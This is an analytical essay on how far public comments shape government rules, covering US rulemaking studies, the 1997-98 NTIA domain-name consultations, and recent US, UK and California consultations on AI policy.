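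An agency's stated agreement with a comment is a fairly good sign that the comment's wording will appear in the rule, but a bare acknowledgement is not. When an agency said it agreed, the wording appeared in the rule 74 percent of the time. The figure was 53 percent when the agency partly agreed and 2.5 percent when it only acknowledged the comment, about the same as when it disagreed outright.

The 11 to 26 percent range covers only comments that the software matched to a changed provision, and the agency kept about half of the provisions as proposed, so the range does not give a comment's overall chance of getting its wording into a rule. Of the modified provisions, 24 percent looked like unrelated provisions that the software had wrongly paired, and another 39 percent involved only cosmetic edits or clearer definitions. However, a person who checked 51 of the cases labeled as direct uptake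 confirmed 80 percent of them, so the wording in those cases did usually match.

Shared wording does not show where the agency got it. Several commenters may have proposed the same phrase, or another department may have suggested it in a meeting. The numbers are good evidence that comments and final rules often share language, but weaker evidence that agencies took that language from the comments.

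### Why two counts of the same process disagree

Spangher and colleagues found that 57 percent of proposed provisions survive into the final rule. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules over the same decade and put the figure at 32 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted.

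One reason for the 25-point gap between the two studies is how they treat modified provisions. Spangher and colleagues could compare the proposed and final texts in 6,954 dockets. Agencies kept 80,246 proposed provisions as they were, modified 12,466 and dropped 70,279. The 57 percent survival rate includes the modified provisions, and without them it falls to 49 percent. Leahey describes the surviving third as "unchanged" in one place and as still recognizable in another, so it is unclear whether the 32 percent includes modified obligations. If it leaves them out, adding back the roughly 2,050 that Leahey found would raise it to about 41 percent and narrow the gap to 16 points.

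The rules for matching provisions probably explain more. Leahey's software breaks each obligation into an actor, a verb such as "must" or "may", an action and an object, then looks for the same structure in the final rule. Suppose a proposal says the operator must inspect the equipment, and the final rule says the equipment must undergo inspection by its operator. The duty is the same, but the software might record one obligation as removed and another as added. Leahey acknowledges that the method tracks structure rather than meaning.

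Spangher and colleagues used a language model for this task and told it to ignore small differences in wording and numbering, and to choose "modified" over "removed" in uncertain cases. The second instruction tends to raise the survival rate, while a method based on sentence structure tends to lower it.

Fan and Yao show that the measured amount of change between proposed and final rules can depend heavily on how obligations are matched. They compared EPA rules using software that scored the similarity of passages. When they required a surviving obligation to appear in the same numbered section as before, the software classed 61.8 percent of obligations as modified. When they dropped that requirement, the figure for the same rules fell to 27.4 percent. The EPA often renumbers provisions that it otherwise keeps, and the stricter test had treated many of these as changed.

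The unit of counting also affects what changes a study records. Leahey counts instructions to an actor, sentence by sentence, while Spangher and colleagues also count exceptions and conditions separately. One of their examples is a rule that closes part of an Alaskan river to everyone except people the agency authorizes. They count the ban as one provision and the exception as another. If the agency had later deleted the exception, they would have recorded one provision as surviving and one as dropped, while a count of whole sentences would have shown one altered sentence.

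The two studies also cover different mixes of rules. In Leahey's data, survival ranged from about 19 percent at the Interior Department to about 57 percent at the Treasury, so the average depends heavily on which agencies are in the sample. The FAA issued more than a quarter of the proposed rules in the larger dataset. Many FAA rules are directives about particular aircraft parts, and the agency may have less reason to rewrite these than a contested policy.

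Nobody has run both methods on the same set of rules, so we can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains. The matching rule is the most suspect because it also affects a conclusion the two studies share. Leahey argues that rulemaking filters obligations more than it edits them, since agencies removed more than six times as many obligations as they modified. The larger dataset gives a similar ratio. Fan and Yao, however, found that the EPA had dropped only 1.6 percent of obligations and modified 27.4 percent. Their software looked for the closest passage anywhere in the final rule and accepted a fairly loose resemblance, so it rarely classified an obligation as removed.

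Software can also misclassify how important a change is. Fan and Yao read 116 heavily commented obligations that the software had classed as either lightly edited or substantively modified. The software had classed 58 as lightly edited. Fan and Yao, who did not see its labels, classed only 15 that way, because small changes in wording often altered what a company would have to do.

None of these survival rates measures influence. An agency may drop a provision because of a comment, a lawsuit or a new president, or because it reconsidered, and comparing the texts doesn't show which.

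### Whether comments explain the changes

Fan and Yao tried to connect the changes to the comments. They matched 70,075 usable comments from 36 EPA rulemakings between 2010 and 2022 to the obligations each comment addressed. They could extract proposed obligations from 29 of the rulemakings, for a total of 12,243. Commenters addressed only 684 of these, or 5.6 percent.

The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the others. Comments could have led to the additional revisions, but a contentious rulemaking may also attract many comments and change a great deal for other reasons. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were still about one and a half times as high for the heavily discussed ones. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out either no difference or a difference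 nearly twice as large.

The side commenters took did not seem to matter either. The EPA revised 62 percent of obligations that had at least one opponent and 68 percent of those that had at least one supporter, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the agency had been following the balance of opinion, it should have revised opposed obligations more often than supported ones. The comparison is rough because some obligations had both opponents and supporters.

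The EPA changed more than half of all the obligations, but commenters had addressed only 684 of the total. Even if the agency had revised all 684, about nine in ten revisions would have been to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

That figure is probably too high. More than half of EPA comments arrive only as attachments, which organizations often use for their longest arguments, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of about 1,600 of these. A comment attacking a rule's whole basis could also lead the agency to rewrite many obligations the commenter never mentioned. Still, comments on particular obligations could explain most of the revisions only if these errors were very large. Fan and Yao suggest that many of the revisions resulted from review by the White House budget office, technical reconsideration inside the agency, deadlines and lawsuits.

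Outsiders can also influence a rule outside the formal comment period. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) traced the full histories of 125 rules from the early 1980s to 2009, covering the EPA's chemical testing requirements, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's workplace standards, and the FCC's rules. In all three programs, agencies dealt with interested parties throughout the process, and much of the participation that had an effect took place before or after the comment period.

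Any study that starts with the published proposal can seriously underestimate influence exerted before it appeared. For example, a company might persuade an agency in private before the proposal is published, then send a short comment supporting it. If the agency changes nothing, a comparison of texts would show no uptake from the company, although it may have had more influence than anyone else. Wagner and colleagues also found that the three agencies worked in very different ways, so other agencies may not behave like the EPA.

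### What large numbers of comments achieve

Advocacy groups and trade associations often give supporters a letter to sign and send. Spangher and colleagues grouped nearly identical comments to agencies other than the FCC and found 424 groups of at least 1,000 letters each. These groups made up a fifth of all the comments the researchers sorted. The largest, on the Interior Department's 2017 review of national monuments, contained about 98,000 letters.

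Form letters seem to have little direct effect. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla et al., 2020) examines 1,049 letter campaigns aimed at 22 EPA rules. The EPA was more likely to refer to detailed comments from organizations than to form letters, and its changes to the rules matched the requests in the detailed comments more closely. This is probably because form letters seldom contain facts or legal arguments that the agency must address.

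Judge-Lord, in *Policy Influence*, objects to that comparison. The same organization may send both a long technical comment and thousands of letters, using the letters to add political weight to the comment. A fairer test is whether groups do better with a campaign than without one. Judge-Lord sorted commenters into 256 coalitions, many of them single organizations, and had research assistants compare each coalition's demands with the final rule. They scored the result from −2, where the rule moved the opposite way, to 2, where the coalition got most of what it wanted.

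Two of the cases show that the number of comments may matter little. Environmental groups sent about 944,000 comments, along with a 69-page technical comment, in support of what became a 2015 rule on which waters the Clean Water Act protects. The final rule kept the protections they valued and added some of those they had asked for, so the groups received a score of 1. A coalition of three environmental groups received the same score on an air-pollution rule without a letter campaign.

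Across the whole sample, Judge-Lord found little evidence that campaigns improved a coalition's results. Public-interest coalitions that ran campaigns did worse than those that did not, but the letters probably did not hurt their case. Such groups often campaign in fights they expect to lose, because a campaign brings in members and donors for the next one. The sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit.

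Campaigns may have more effect on politicians. Rules that drew more mass comments also drew more comments from members of Congress, though the correlation was modest and a controversial rule would attract both anyway. Judge-Lord writes that coalitions did better when more legislators backed them, but the chapter's main statistical model shows almost no relationship between legislators' support and a coalition's success. The strongest predictor of success was supporting the rule as proposed, which was associated with an increase of about 1.5 points on the scale. Supporters succeed whenever the agency leaves its proposal unchanged, so these results show movement and agreement but little evidence that comments persuaded the agency.

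The extreme case is the FCC's 2017 proceeding on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The proceeding drew around 25 million submissions and became notorious because millions of them were fake. Spangher and colleagues attribute most of the submissions to organized campaigns and note that some were automated or carried the names of people who had not sent them.

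Unusually, the FCC cited individual comments by identification number when it explained its decision. Cassandra Handan-Nader used these citations to recover about 1,200 links between comments and the agency's responses, about one for every 20,000 submissions. When Spangher and colleagues tested their software on this material, it found about nine more links for each one she had recovered, because agencies often answer a group of commenters without naming them. The total is still only about one link for every 2,000 submissions.

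The FCC repealed the rules as planned. The false comments probably had little effect on that decision, since the agency was not treating comments as votes and had settled on its plan before they arrived. They did more harm to the docket, which nobody could use afterwards as a measure of public opinion. Later campaigns may be harder to detect, because the usual software looks for nearly identical letters and a language model can now write each one differently.

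### When there is no draft to compare

Nearly all of this research concerns proposed rules, because researchers can compare the text of a proposed rule with the final one. A request for comment contains no draft of the decision, which makes both uptake and movement hard to define.

The DOCKET dataset includes 19 NTIA dockets and more than 3,600 usable comments, but only two proposed NTIA rules. The software found no links between a comment and a provision in a final NTIA rule. This result does not show whether NTIA's staff used the comments, because the agency mostly asks questions and writes reports, and the method was not designed to trace comments into reports.

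Tran and colleagues included requests for information in their study of 40 federal dockets on AI, but they measured the evidence that commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it. They also chose only dockets that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance, so their data exclude requests without such a response.

Early comments probably matter more than comments on a proposed rule. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue that agencies are generally most open to alternatives before they publish a proposal. If supporting the proposal is the best predictor of a comment's success, as the findings on proposed rules suggest, people who help shape the proposal have an advantage over those who react to it. Wagner and colleagues found that outsiders affect rules before they are proposed, although much of the contact was between agencies and parties already dealing with them, and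 may not resemble an open request for comment.

Early comments may have less influence than comments on proposed rules, partly because nobody has to answer them. If Love is right that agencies cite comments largely to protect their rules in court, they have much less reason to engage with comments that won't come up in court. An early comment also has to affect a report or a proposal, and then the recipient of that document has to act on it, perhaps years later and under a different government. And an agency may have made up its mind before it asks for comments. The *Regulatory Glossary*, a guide to rulemaking terms, notes that agencies sometimes issue an early notice to test the public's reaction to a proposal.

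These arguments are compatible. An early comment can affect larger questions, such as whether to regulate at all, but it is easier for an agency to ignore than a comment on a proposed rule and more likely to end in no decision. The average early comment may therefore achieve less, while the few that succeed may achieve much more. The statistical studies cannot test this because they cover only comments made after the agency has settled those larger questions.

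When an agency cites comments in a voluntary report, it isn't doing so to satisfy a court, so the citations may be better evidence that staff found the comments useful. But the agency may still have cited them only to support a conclusion it had already reached. To find out, a researcher would need drafts of the policy from before and after the agency asked for comments, and a record of who asked for what.

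## Tracing influence in the internet naming consultations of 1997 and 1998

In 1997 and 1998 the US government twice asked the public how it should give up control of internet names. NTIA published a draft policy between the two rounds and a final one after the second, so researchers can compare the two texts and look for comments that might explain each difference.

The domain name system translates memorable names into the numbers computers use to find one another. Each name ends in a top-level domain, such as .com or .org, and thirteen root servers hold the list of these domains. Two US government contractors ran much of the system in 1997. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, headed the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which handed out blocks of numbers under a Defense Department contract. Network Solutions, a Virginia company, was the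 only seller of names in .com, .net and .org under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. It also kept the master copy of the root list.

Registrations in the three domains had grown from about 400 a month in 1993 to as many as 70,000 a month in 1996, and the company's agreement was due to expire in 1998. Customers disliked the monopoly, and trademark owners disliked strangers registering their brands. IANA and the Internet Society, an international membership body, had already organized a committee to find a solution. The committee proposed that many competing companies sell names in seven new top-level domains, and that the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, have a role in trademark disputes. Critics complained that engineers had dominated the committee and businesses had too little say.

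### From the questions to a draft

On July 1, 1997, President Clinton directed the Secretary of Commerce to privatize the domain name system. The Department of Commerce published its *Request for Comments* (1997) on domain names the next day, so the president had already decided to privatize the system when the public was asked how to do it. The department asked 28 numbered questions, allowed 47 days for answers, and said it had not endorsed any plan.

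NTIA received more than 430 comments, totaling some 1,500 pages. They varied widely. In NTIA's *Domain Name Comments Received After the August 18, 1997 Deadline* (1997), number 409 is a one-sentence email asking, among other things, for as few top-level domains as possible, and number 410 is a submission from the US Council for International Business.

NTIA published a summary of the comments, which it failed to do in 2024. According to NTIA's *Registration and Administration of Internet Domain Names* (1997), respondents overwhelmingly wanted the private sector to run the system. Engineers generally favored new top-level domains, while trademark owners mostly opposed them. Most commenters who mentioned the international committee's plan supported it.

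NTIA released its draft, known as the Green Paper, on January 30, 1998. The Green Paper proposed handing management of the domain name system to a new non-profit corporation. Until the corporation was ready, the government would let up to five new registries open, each keeping the database for one new top-level domain.

Some of the draft matched the comments. Almost nobody had wanted a single registrar to control a domain, and NTIA proposed that every registry deal with all qualified registrars on equal terms. But the international committee had recommended shared domains before the consultation began, so NTIA could have taken the idea from the committee. NTIA did not adopt the committee's plan as a whole, despite the support for it.

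NTIA also cited "widespread public input" as a reason to introduce competition before the corporation was ready. In its own summary, however, NTIA had reported that respondents cared more about getting the right answers than about moving quickly. The claim may still have been sincere, since most respondents did want competition and officials had talked to people outside the docket. There is no earlier draft to compare, so there is no way to tell how much the first round changed NTIA's mind.

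### What changed in the second round

NTIA published the Green Paper, *Improvement of Technical Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), in the Federal Register on February 20, 1998. NTIA had received more than 650 comments when the comment period closed on March 23, and it considered later ones too. It published the final version, *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), known as the White Paper, on June 10. In it NTIA summarized the main comments on 13 subjects and replied to them.

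| Issue | Green Paper | White Paper | Reason NTIA gave for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New top-level domains | Up to five during the transition | None for now; the new corporation would decide | Most commenters wanted the corporation to decide |
| The corporation's board | 15 seats, with a suggested allocation | A list of interests to balance, with no number of seats for each | Public comment, and the difficulty of satisfying every group |
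| Trademark disputes | Each registry would run its own procedure, subject to minimum standards | WIPO would recommend a uniform approach | Most commenters wanted uniformity |
| Role of the US government | Set criteria for registries and registrars; end oversight by September 30, 2000 | Leave the criteria to the corporation; same final date | Commenters objected to the government setting criteria |
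| Legal form | Proposed rule | Statement of policy without the force of law | The comments, the changes that followed from them, and fast-moving technology |

The clearest trace of influence is a one-word change. NTIA had proposed that the corporation "coordinate the development" of certain technical parameters. This alarmed the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the voluntary body that develops internet standards, because it seemed to put the corporation in charge of the IETF's work. On February 23, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB, 1998), a committee of the IETF, asked Ira Magaziner, the White House official handling the policy, to replace "development" with "assignment", which is the word used in the White Paper.

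Magaziner conceded the point that same day. Cook (1998), in *don't fall victim to FUD*, quotes him as saying that "development" was clearly the wrong word and that a number of people had pointed this out. He was not yet sure that "assignment" was the right replacement. So outsiders caused the correction and probably supplied the word, although the IAB does not deserve sole credit. The government also gave up nothing by making the change, because officials had never meant to take over the IETF's work.

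Dropping the five new domains was a much larger concession. NTIA had hoped to start its plan in April 1998, and companies were waiting to apply. But the Green Paper had also said that the government would ideally leave new domains to the corporation, and might have to if NTIA's plan failed to win "substantial consensus". The commenters showed that this consensus was missing, and NTIA fell back on waiting, an option it had raised before they responded.

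NTIA published a plan and a starting date, met strong opposition, and gave up the plan. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the 2024 proceeding on open-weight models, where most comments supported what the government was already doing.

Some commenters made a smaller gain in the White Paper's text on the board. The Green Paper had left internet service providers off its list of groups that the board should represent. A number of commenters said the proposed seats did not reflect the providers' interests, and NTIA added providers to the list in the White Paper. That counts as uptake, but NTIA had stopped assigning seats by then, so being listed did not guarantee the providers a place on the board.

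Trademark owners had mixed results. The Green Paper proposed that registries briefly suspend a name if someone objected within 30 days of its registration. Some commenters replied that this would give trademark owners more power than they had offline, and the White Paper contains no such rule. But the White Paper does recommend reserving certain famous trademarks for their owners. The Green Paper had only asked for views on protecting famous marks, and NTIA's summary of the comments does not identify who wanted this change.

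NTIA also had to decide where trademark owners could sue. It had suggested the courts where the registry, its database or the main root server was located. American trademark owners liked this, but foreign ones protested that it would extend US law across the internet. NTIA kept all three locations and added the registrar's location, which could be in any country. It also limited the courts' power to the disputed name, so they would have none over the person who held it.

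### Requests that NTIA turned down

NTIA kept several proposals that commenters had attacked. The corporation would still have its headquarters in the United States, despite complaints that this would impose American law on everyone. Many commenters wanted the government to withdraw faster, but NTIA kept the deadline of 2000, saying only that it would prefer to finish sooner.

The technical organizations also got less than they asked for. The Internet Society (1998) wanted registries to operate as non-profits because customers who had built a business around a name could not easily leave a registry that raised its prices. *Jon Postel's response to the Green Paper* (1998) also favored a non-profit registry and called for competitive registration to begin under the international committee's model. NTIA said both sides of the argument over for-profit registries had considerable merit, left the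 matter to the corporation, and repeated its preference for competition.

Many commenters feared that Network Solutions would keep its hold on .com, but the White Paper moved away from what they wanted. The Green Paper had listed firm terms, including a clear separation between the company's registry and registrar businesses and the surrender of the main root server on request. In the White Paper, NTIA said more generally that it expected commitments on pricing, equal access and the sharing of databases and software. NTIA's upcoming negotiations with the company, which claimed rights in the .com database, probably explain the vaguer wording better than the comments do.

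The change from a proposed rule to a policy statement is also hard to credit to commenters, because NTIA reported no request for it. Once NTIA had removed the allocation of seats, the new domains and the minimum dispute procedures, it had little left to put in a binding regulation. *What's In a Name* (Zittrain, 2002) sums up the government's message to the internet as "Govern yourself." A policy statement also spared NTIA from defending a rule in court, which it may have welcomed because some people had already questioned whether the proposed rule was legal.

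### Comments or political pressure

Europe's objections show why it is hard to separate the effect of the comments from that of outside pressure. Chapman (1998) reported in the newspaper *European Voice* that the European Union (EU) had criticized the one-month deadline, the American bias of the new domains, and NTIA's failure to mention the 88 registrars that had joined the international committee's system. In the same letter, the EU complained that NTIA had left out WIPO's dispute procedure, and the EU demanded bilateral meetings.

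That letter was a response to a public consultation, but it also came from a major trading partner. The European Commission's *Internet Governance* (1998) records that Commission officials met their American counterparts several times after sending it. The Commission then judged that the new policy answered many of the criticisms from the EU and a large number of others. The Commission had reason to present the outcome as a success, but the changes fit its account. NTIA withdrew the new domains and brought in WIPO. It also let governments advise the corporation without a vote, whereas the Green Paper had only barred officials from the board.

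The docket cannot show what officials promised each other at those meetings, because conversations left no record comparable to that of written contacts. NTIA was unusually open about the written contacts. The Department of Commerce's *Technical Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), an index to the docket, said that messages about the proposal would be published, including those sent directly to officials.

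Trademark owners are another possible cause of the postponement. They had mostly opposed new domains since 1997, so delay suited them as well as it suited Europe. Mueller's *Ruling the Root* treats control of the root list as a way to protect trademarks, and on that view the owners' interests mattered more than the number or quality of the comments. The new recommendation on famous marks fits this account, though the loss of the 30-day suspension fits it less well.

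The IAB and the Internet Society had asked the government to let the internet community decide the number of new domains. They wanted more domains eventually and trademark owners wanted few or none, but both sides could accept a delay. Because so many groups were pressing for the same change, NTIA might have dropped the five domains even if any one group had stayed silent. The two drafts are strong evidence that outside opposition changed the decision, but they cannot show how much the public comments contributed.

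### Who was poorly placed to take part

Many comments on the Green Paper came from abroad, some from governments, but foreigners had to learn an unfamiliar procedure quickly. Martin (1998), in *IAB comments on Green Paper*, told colleagues in European networking that he did not know US government procedures or what a proposed rule implied. He worked for an association of research networks, so people outside the field presumably understood even less. DENIC (1998), the registry for German domain names, warned five days before the deadline that those who did not help write the main story would become a footnote.

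The engineers were much better organized. They had mailing lists for debating the text, and Magaziner answered their complaint about "development" within hours. Individual users could send an email as easily as IBM could, but few could follow the subject through two rounds and then meet officials. Groups that spoke for users could also fail. The Domain Name Rights Coalition wanted free speech treated as a core principle, according to ICANNWiki's *Green Paper*. NTIA replied to such suggestions that existing protections were enough.

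Future users had the least chance to be heard. European Voice (1998) reported in June that there were about 2 million existing sites and 100,000 new registrations a month. At that rate, most people who would eventually own a domain name had no reason yet to care who sold it.

The questions NTIA had put off went to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). Burr (1998), an NTIA official, recorded that IANA responded to the White Paper on October 2 by submitting a proposal on ICANN's behalf. The Commerce Department signed an agreement with ICANN in November.

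Commenters who had asked the government to leave decisions to the new corporation, ICANN, now had to persuade that corporation, with fewer legal protections. Froomkin argues in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* that the department was either making rules through ICANN, and so evading the notice, comment and court review that the Administrative Procedure Act requires, or delegating power unconstitutionally. ICANN said that it acted on the consensus of the internet community. Weinberg (2000) replied in *ICANN and the Problem of Legitimacy* that ICANN had no procedures that could determine whether one existed.

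## Why it matters whether the decision is still open

President Clinton had already decided to privatize the internet naming system, and no comment in the consultations was going to undo that. But NTIA had left itself free to drop the five new domains, and it did.

A decision is open to the extent that the body making it is uncommitted and able to act on the responses it receives. Officials may have no fixed view but lack the power to do what respondents ask, or they may have the power but be bound by a promise they cannot break. A stated preference does not close a decision by itself, because a government can easily drop an option it has said it favors, though a signed order is harder to drop.

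To test whether openness matters, a researcher has to judge how open a decision was from what officials had said and done before the responses arrived. Otherwise the argument is circular, because any decision that changed after a consultation will look open in hindsight.

People who organize letter campaigns rely on the number of comments instead. The evidence that this works is mixed. Most of the research on US rules suggests that mass comments have little effect, but Tran and colleagues also cite work by Yackee and colleagues showing that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments. A large docket can also contain little substance. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI and set aside 10,452 as too short to contain much. Individuals had sent about 80 percent of the comments set aside.

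If the openness of a decision matters more than the number of responses, a small consultation on an unsettled question should change more than a huge one on a settled question. Three AI consultations allow a rough test. Two drew more than 10,000 responses each, and the third drew a little over 60.

### The US AI Action Plan

On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking the previous administration's order on AI, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

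The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for ideas two weeks later. The notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), took the order's goal as given. It asked which actions would sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies, and it said the previous administration's order had hampered innovation. It listed about 20 topics, including chips, energy, intellectual property and export controls. Respondents had 37 days to submit up to 15 pages, and OSTP promised only to take their comments "into consideration". There was little point in arguing with the goal, though respondents could suggest ways to reach it.

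The government received 10,068 responses, excluding duplicates and irrelevant submissions, according to *Comments Received in Response to*, the official list from NITRD, the office that collected them. About 755 came from organizations and academics and nearly all the rest from individuals, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025. IAPP compared it with the 755 comments and found that it included several popular requests from organizations, such as AI education and retraining, more data centers with a stronger electricity grid, and closer cooperation between government and industry.

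Many organizations also wanted a federal privacy law and some kind of guardrail on high-risk uses of AI, but the plan proposes no privacy law and sets no clear rules for those uses. It gives no guidance on copyright, although nearly all of the individual commenters, more than 9,000 people, raised the risk that AI companies would infringe copyright when training their models. The plan does include measures that few organizations had made a priority, such as keeping "woke AI" out of government, and it tells agencies to consider a state's AI regulations when they award money for AI.

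*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) uses software to identify the main topics in the letters and in the plan. It concludes that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. Individuals wrote more about AI's effects on life, and their concerns are less well represented.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) found in *The People Have Spoken* that the private sector broadly supported American leadership and light regulation, though companies differed among themselves. The executive order had set out much the same program before anyone could comment, so this agreement could have arisen without the comments influencing policy.

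Observers nonetheless gave the comments, or the people behind them, a good deal of credit for the plan. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* calls the plan "the product" of the request for information. Among critics, the AI Now Institute's directors say in *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation* that Big Tech interests wrote the plan. More than 90 organizations had put out a rival plan the day before.

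Anthropic, an AI company, said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own response to the request. In the same statement, quoted in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the company then spoke of "alignment" and "a shared understanding", which is a weaker and probably safer claim. Respondents had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution, so any borrowing would be hard to trace.

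Some of the popular ideas were already in circulation before the request, so OSTP could have found them without requesting comments. In a hearing briefing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), House Science Committee staff wrote that the plan incorporated feedback from more than 10,000 comments. They also noted that many of the 89 recommendations a bipartisan House task force made in December 2024 align with the plan, including AI education in schools, better methods for testing AI, and more computing power for researchers.

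The order explains the missing guardrails well enough, since they would have conflicted with its stated purpose. It does not explain the omission of copyright, which the notice had listed as a topic under intellectual property. The second half of the definition partly explains that omission, because only Congress could change the copyright statute or pass a general privacy law, and the plan was a list of actions for federal agencies. But OSTP could still have recommended legislation. IAPP thought the White House was avoiding legislative fights and controversial subjects.

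### The UK consultation on copyright and AI

The British government asked a narrower question. From December 17, 2024 to February 25, 2025, it consulted on whether AI developers should need permission to train their models on copyright works. It offered four options:

- leave the law alone;
- require a license in every case;
- let developers use any work under a broad exception to copyright;
- allow the exception but let owners opt out, and make developers more open about what they use.

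The government said that it preferred the last of these.

The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI received 11,520 responses, according to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most reflected the views of copyright owners and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* reported that only 3 percent of respondents backed the government's option, while more than 88 percent wanted developers to get permission first. TechRadar's headline wrongly presents this as public opinion.

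The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages. Creators predictably objected, fearing that a broad exception would undermine the value of their work and thinking that opting out would be impractical. But some people in the AI and research sectors also objected, arguing that the option was more restrictive than the rules in other countries and so would not make Britain competitive. The government now had evidence that some of the intended beneficiaries of its compromise did not want it either.

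Meanwhile Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Members of the House of Lords wanted it to make AI developers disclose the copyright works they had used, and the government resisted. The bill became law on June 19, 2025 without that duty, but it required the government to study the matter. Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, describes this requirement as part of a compromise in the parliamentary debates.

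Section 135 of the act required an economic impact assessment, and section 136 required a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The government had nine months to publish both (Wilkins, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, 2026). Section 137 required an interim progress statement, which the government issued on December 15, 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

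The report and the assessment came out on March 18, 2026, at the very end of the period. The government wrote that the exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and the speed of change in the AI industry and abroad. It adopted none of the other options. It said it would gather more evidence and not reform copyright law until it was confident that a reform would meet its objectives.

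So the law on AI training stayed as it was. Fairhurst wrote that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" and would see how litigation, the economy and other countries' rules developed. Litigation may not settle much soon. In the best-known British case, Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI, but many of the most interesting claims fell away at trial, and DLA Piper expected any appeal to take many months.

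The respondents had stopped a proposal, but they had not won the rule most of them wanted, which would have required a license in every case. Most also wanted developers to disclose their training sources, and the government offered to work with industry on best practice while it watched how disclosure rules fared elsewhere. It did propose one definite change, which was to remove the protection UK law gives to works that a computer generates without a human author. Most people who answered the question about this protection wanted it removed, and the government had seen no evidence of its continuing value.

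The comments were only part of the reason for this. The peers were pressing the government at the same time, as Europe had pressed the US over domain names, and many of the same creators were presumably behind both the letters and the lobbying. By 2026 the government also doubted that a reform would attract much investment, partly because developers can train their models in whichever country has the most permissive law.

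### The California report and SB 53

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. He objected to singling out models by cost and size with too little regard for how people used them, but he did not reject regulation altogether. That same month he asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to prepare a report on governing generative AI. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which states that his request included "the development of suitable guardrails to minimize material risks".

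The working group published a draft with a feedback form on March 18, 2025, and received more than 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, a far more even spread than in either of the large consultations. The group published its final report on June 17.

Unlike OSTP, the group included an account of what respondents had said and what it had changed. It did not link each change to a comment, and it credited its own further review and the pace of events as well as the feedback. Some changes still match requests quite closely:

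| What respondents raised in the draft | What the group changed |
|---|---|
| The discussion of whistleblowers needed development | Added protections for people who are not employees |
| The draft lacked precise definitions of the incidents that developers should report | Put more stress on starting with a narrow definition, so that trivial reports do not hide serious ones |
| Some wanted a firmer rejection of thresholds based on computing power; others called such thresholds useful and necessary | Strengthened its criticism of relying on computing power alone |
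| Disclosure should have a purpose and lead to accountability | Said that transparency is most valuable when people can act on it |

Respondents disagreed about computing power, so the group had to take a side and could not do so by counting comments. It also kept its own view despite many of the criticisms. For example, some respondents thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. The group added material on positive incentives but kept its general approach of "trust but verify". It set aside comments on jobs, education and research funding as outside its scope. Many of those who wrote about open models pointed to NTIA's 2024 report as a starting point, so that report continued to play a small part in state policy.

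The report did not endorse any bill. But Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a smaller bill in the legislature. That bill, SB 53, dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, weeks after the final report, he amended it to require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and he said the amendments drew on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

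The act follows the report on its main themes of transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, but differs on the details. The group called outside evaluation a key instrument and favored legal protection for independent researchers who test models, but SB 53 requires no independent audits and gives those researchers no such protection. The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Using two measures is consistent with the group's advice not to rely on computing power alone. The choice of revenue fits the group's advice less well, because the group had warned against ordinary measures of company size that ignore how the AI industry works.

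The bill already existed when the report came out, and its author then added matching provisions. This order of events is good evidence that the report influenced the law. It is much weaker evidence that the 60 submissions did, because the March draft already had sections on transparency and incident reporting. The ideas also did not originate with the group, since legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that would have AI companies publish safety protocols. The report's particular contribution was probably political. Newsom had vetoed one bill and then chosen the experts, which made it easier for him to sign another that followed their advice.

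### Comparing the three

| | US AI Action Plan | UK copyright and AI | California report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Executive order of January 2025 | The government's own consultation; the 2025 act later ordered reports | Governor's request of September 2024 |
| Settled before the consultation | The goal of dominance and lighter regulation | Nothing formally, but the government named a preferred option | That California should have guardrails of some kind |
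| Still open | Which measures would serve the goal | Which of four options to adopt, if any | What the guardrails should be |
| Responses | 10,068 | 11,520 | More than 60 |
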